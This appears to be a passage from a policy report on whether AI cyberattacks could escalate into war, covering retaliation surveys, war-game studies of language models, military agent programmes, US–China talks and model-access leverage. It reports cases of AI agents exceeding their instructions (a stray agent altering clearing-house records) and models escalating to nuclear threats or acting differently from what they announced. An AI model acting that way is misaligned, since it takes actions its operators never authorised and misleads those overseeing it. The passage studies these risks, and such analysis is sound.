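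Surveys also suggest that many people prefer a mild response. In an experiment described in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), about 52% of 800 online participants chose to calm the dispute, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% wanted offensive cyber operations.

Other researchers tested whether the means of attack matters when the harm is the same. Schneider (2018) gave each American participant one of nine scenarios describing an attack on a US power plant. The scenarios varied the means (hacking, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon) and the harm (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout). Participants then said whether they supported retaliatory air strikes. According to *Responding to Uncertainty*, Kreps and Schneider reported in 2019 that people were less willing to retaliate for a cyber operation than for a physical one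 with the same effects.

An experiment in *Responding to Uncertainty* found high support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack. Support varied most with the attack's covertness, meaning how certain the attacker's identity was and when it became known, both of which agents could affect.

### Does this evidence cover attacks at machine speed?

The historical cases and surveys leave out conditions that could matter in an AI cyberattack. In the historical cases, people directed the operations, often over months. Survey participants read a finished account of an attack and had no deadline. The historical cases also don't include the most dangerous setting, a military crisis between the United States and China. As of 2020, the two countries had not had one since both developed offensive cyber capabilities in the mid-2000s.

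The risk of escalation also depends on how many intrusions are discovered. Suppose that during a crisis each discovery has an independent 1% chance of provoking force. Ten discoveries would give about a 10% chance of at least one violent response, and 100 would give about a 63% chance. Real incidents would not be independent, but if agents make intrusions ten times as common, a violent response could become much more likely even if states show restraint in 99% of cases.

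The speed of an AI cyberattack affects how much damage it does more than it affects whether states go to war, because people still make that decision. A government that has lost a day's settlement records can wait a week before it retaliates. Leaders are under more pressure to act at once if they expect to lose something they need for a response, such as military communications, or if they have allowed their own agents to retaliate automatically.

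Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, argues that AI will make hacking between states less intense. He thinks language models are much better at detection, which defenders need, than at deception, which attackers need. Large organisations also have more data for a defensive model to analyse, so the defender's advantage should be greatest where the stakes are highest. However, he allows that as hacking becomes harder, a state might gamble on a single dramatic strike, which would raise the risk of unintended escalation.

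Some of Maschmeyer's argument, published on 8 April 2026, is already out of date. He noted that agents mostly relied on known tools, but the agents that solved Zero Energy built some of their own. His point about deception has held up better, since GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at breaking in but barely better at avoiding detection. His forecast assumes that defenders patch quickly, which most currently don't.

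The case for restraint is therefore strong for an isolated attack in peacetime, but much weaker during a crisis, such as when an intrusion is found in a clearing house three days after a naval collision.

### War games with language models

A government might also ask a language model how to respond to an attack. Even if a person makes the final decision, a model that tends to recommend escalation could influence the options that person sees.

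*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes an early experiment in which five models played the leaders of eight invented countries. One version of the experiment began with a cyberattack. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

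In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave in or withdrew.

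Deadlines changed the models' behaviour. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of those with one. Payne's totals imply that there were only 4 games without a deadline and 8 with one, so the exact percentages mean little. But GPT-5.2 had seemed passive, and it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to lose on time, which is worrying for crises that move at machine speed. Payne also made the game occasionally replace a player's action with a more aggressive one and tell only that player. Similarly, only B would know that its agent had strayed.

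In August, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) published a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, varied the country and the wording, asked each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended threats, and no model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers.

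The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models recommended nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in military doctrine.

Models behaved more calmly in other tests. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with people in four simulations of real crises. The models' choices were similar to people's at first but diverged in later rounds. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation.

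A model's behaviour in these experiments depends heavily on their design. Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice questions didn't offer private talks with the other side or requests for more information, though either might be a sensible response to a suspicious intrusion. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers. The study had no human answers for comparison, and all the models it tested are older than GPT-6.2 Astra. The experiments give a defence ministry good reason not to trust a single answer from a model, but they can't be used to estimate the chance of war.

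### Armed forces and their agents

The United States has been the most open about its plans. In its cyber strategy of March 2026, it promises to adopt agents for "network defense and disruption". Cyber Command, which runs US military operations in computer networks, requested $5 million for its main AI effort in fiscal 2026 and $138 million for 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*). *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (Axios, 2026) reported that the command's first AI officer was responsible for bringing AI into offensive and defensive work and was open to using foreign models.

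The US Army wants agents that can hack adversaries without step-by-step direction, according to documents obtained for *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026). The programme, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, is at an early stage. *Army Cyber Command ECHOTRIBBLE AI Agents* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of Biddle's article, describes software that would move from device to device through a foreign network until it found its target, then disable or delete it. The Army did not answer The Intercept's question about how it would prevent accidental damage.

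Military plans for AI agents may differ greatly from current practice. According to DefenseScoop, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, has said that people remain responsible for all risk and that the Army has "not turned any agents loose" to assume it. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that his command has also planned a whole team of agents to protect networks.

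Intelligence agencies disclose less. Semafor relayed a report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos model for hacking. The Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency. Small Wars Journal (2026), which summarised the Financial Times report, noted that nobody had confirmed the model's use in offensive missions. Public evidence about China and Russia comes mostly from companies that caught suspected state hackers using their products. These cases show that agents have done much of the work in espionage, but they don't show that either government would let an agent sabotage a bank without supervision.

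### What states have promised

In 2015 the members of the United Nations endorsed a set of voluntary norms for cyberspace. Under one of them, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaks international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or disrupts its services to the public. Each country decides which of its systems are critical, but a 2021 UN report gave finance and telecommunications as examples. The norm did not prevent the 2023 cyberattack on Kyivstar, a Ukrainian mobile operator, which cut off service to its customers. It is also hard to apply when an AI agent exceeds its instructions, because the state may not have intended the damage.

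In 2017 Maurer, Levite and Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, proposed a narrower rule for the G20. States would promise not to intentionally manipulate the data and algorithms of financial institutions, and to help one another stop anyone who did. The G20 never adopted the rule. It was more realistic because it didn't restrict ordinary spying, and countries that share a financial system have a common interest in accurate records. But a state largely cut off from that system by sanctions has less to lose if the records are corrupted.

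The United States and China discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that President Xi urged safeguards at the White House on 24 September, while President Trump resisted curbs. The two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such a channel could help in the clearing-house crisis, because B would have someone to call about its stray agent. In 2020, *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* listed the lack of a crisis line for cyberspace among the reasons the two countries might misread each other.

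Trump rejected global AI regulation and Xi called for cooperation on safety when the two met again in Shenzhen in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work.

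| Promise | Status | Would it cover an agent that alters a clearing house's records? |
|---|---|---|
| UN norm (2015) | Voluntary | Yes, if a state intended the damage |
| Carnegie proposal (2017) | Never adopted | Yes, if a state intended the change |
| US–China agreement on military decisions (November 2026) | Spoken account only | Only if both sides treated the operation as military |

*When AI Runs the Operations* argues that a ban on such agents is unrealistic because states have too much to gain from them. It suggests that governments promise to keep the agents away from nuclear command systems and confirm that existing norms apply to them. For the United States, it proposes that high-risk operations require a written risk assessment and then approval by senior officials. This measure needs no foreign agreement, so it is probably the easiest to adopt.

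### Access to models as a means of pressure

A country can also put pressure on another's banks without attacking them. Suppose banks in country A use a model from country B to find security flaws and watch for intruders. B's government can order the developer to cut off their access overnight and restore it once A gives way in a trade dispute. B may not have to cut them off, since the threat alone could worry A's banks. The US export controls of June 2026 showed how quickly access could be lost, although the US government's stated concern was security, not bargaining.

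The European Systemic Risk Board compares such restrictions to existing controls on advanced chips and rare earth minerals. It warns that governments could permanently classify the strongest models as technology with military uses, and might then extend controls even to academic research. If investors thought European banks lacked adequate defences, the banks could face higher borrowing costs and lose business to other regions.

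Governments can put pressure on developers too. In February 2026 the US defense secretary demanded unrestricted military access to Claude and threatened to end a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous lethal targeting or domestic mass surveillance, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude that European users can't treat a developer's safety commitments as a stable substitute for their own controls.

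Open-weight models weaken this leverage, but a bank that used one would still depend on foreign developers for newer versions. The EU has some influence over foreign developers because its AI Act applies to models they sell in Europe, but it can't make another government permit an export.

Cutting off another state's access to an AI model during a military crisis could itself cause escalation. If that state's clearing house relied on the model to detect intruders, its government might take the sudden loss of service as a sign that an attack was about to begin.
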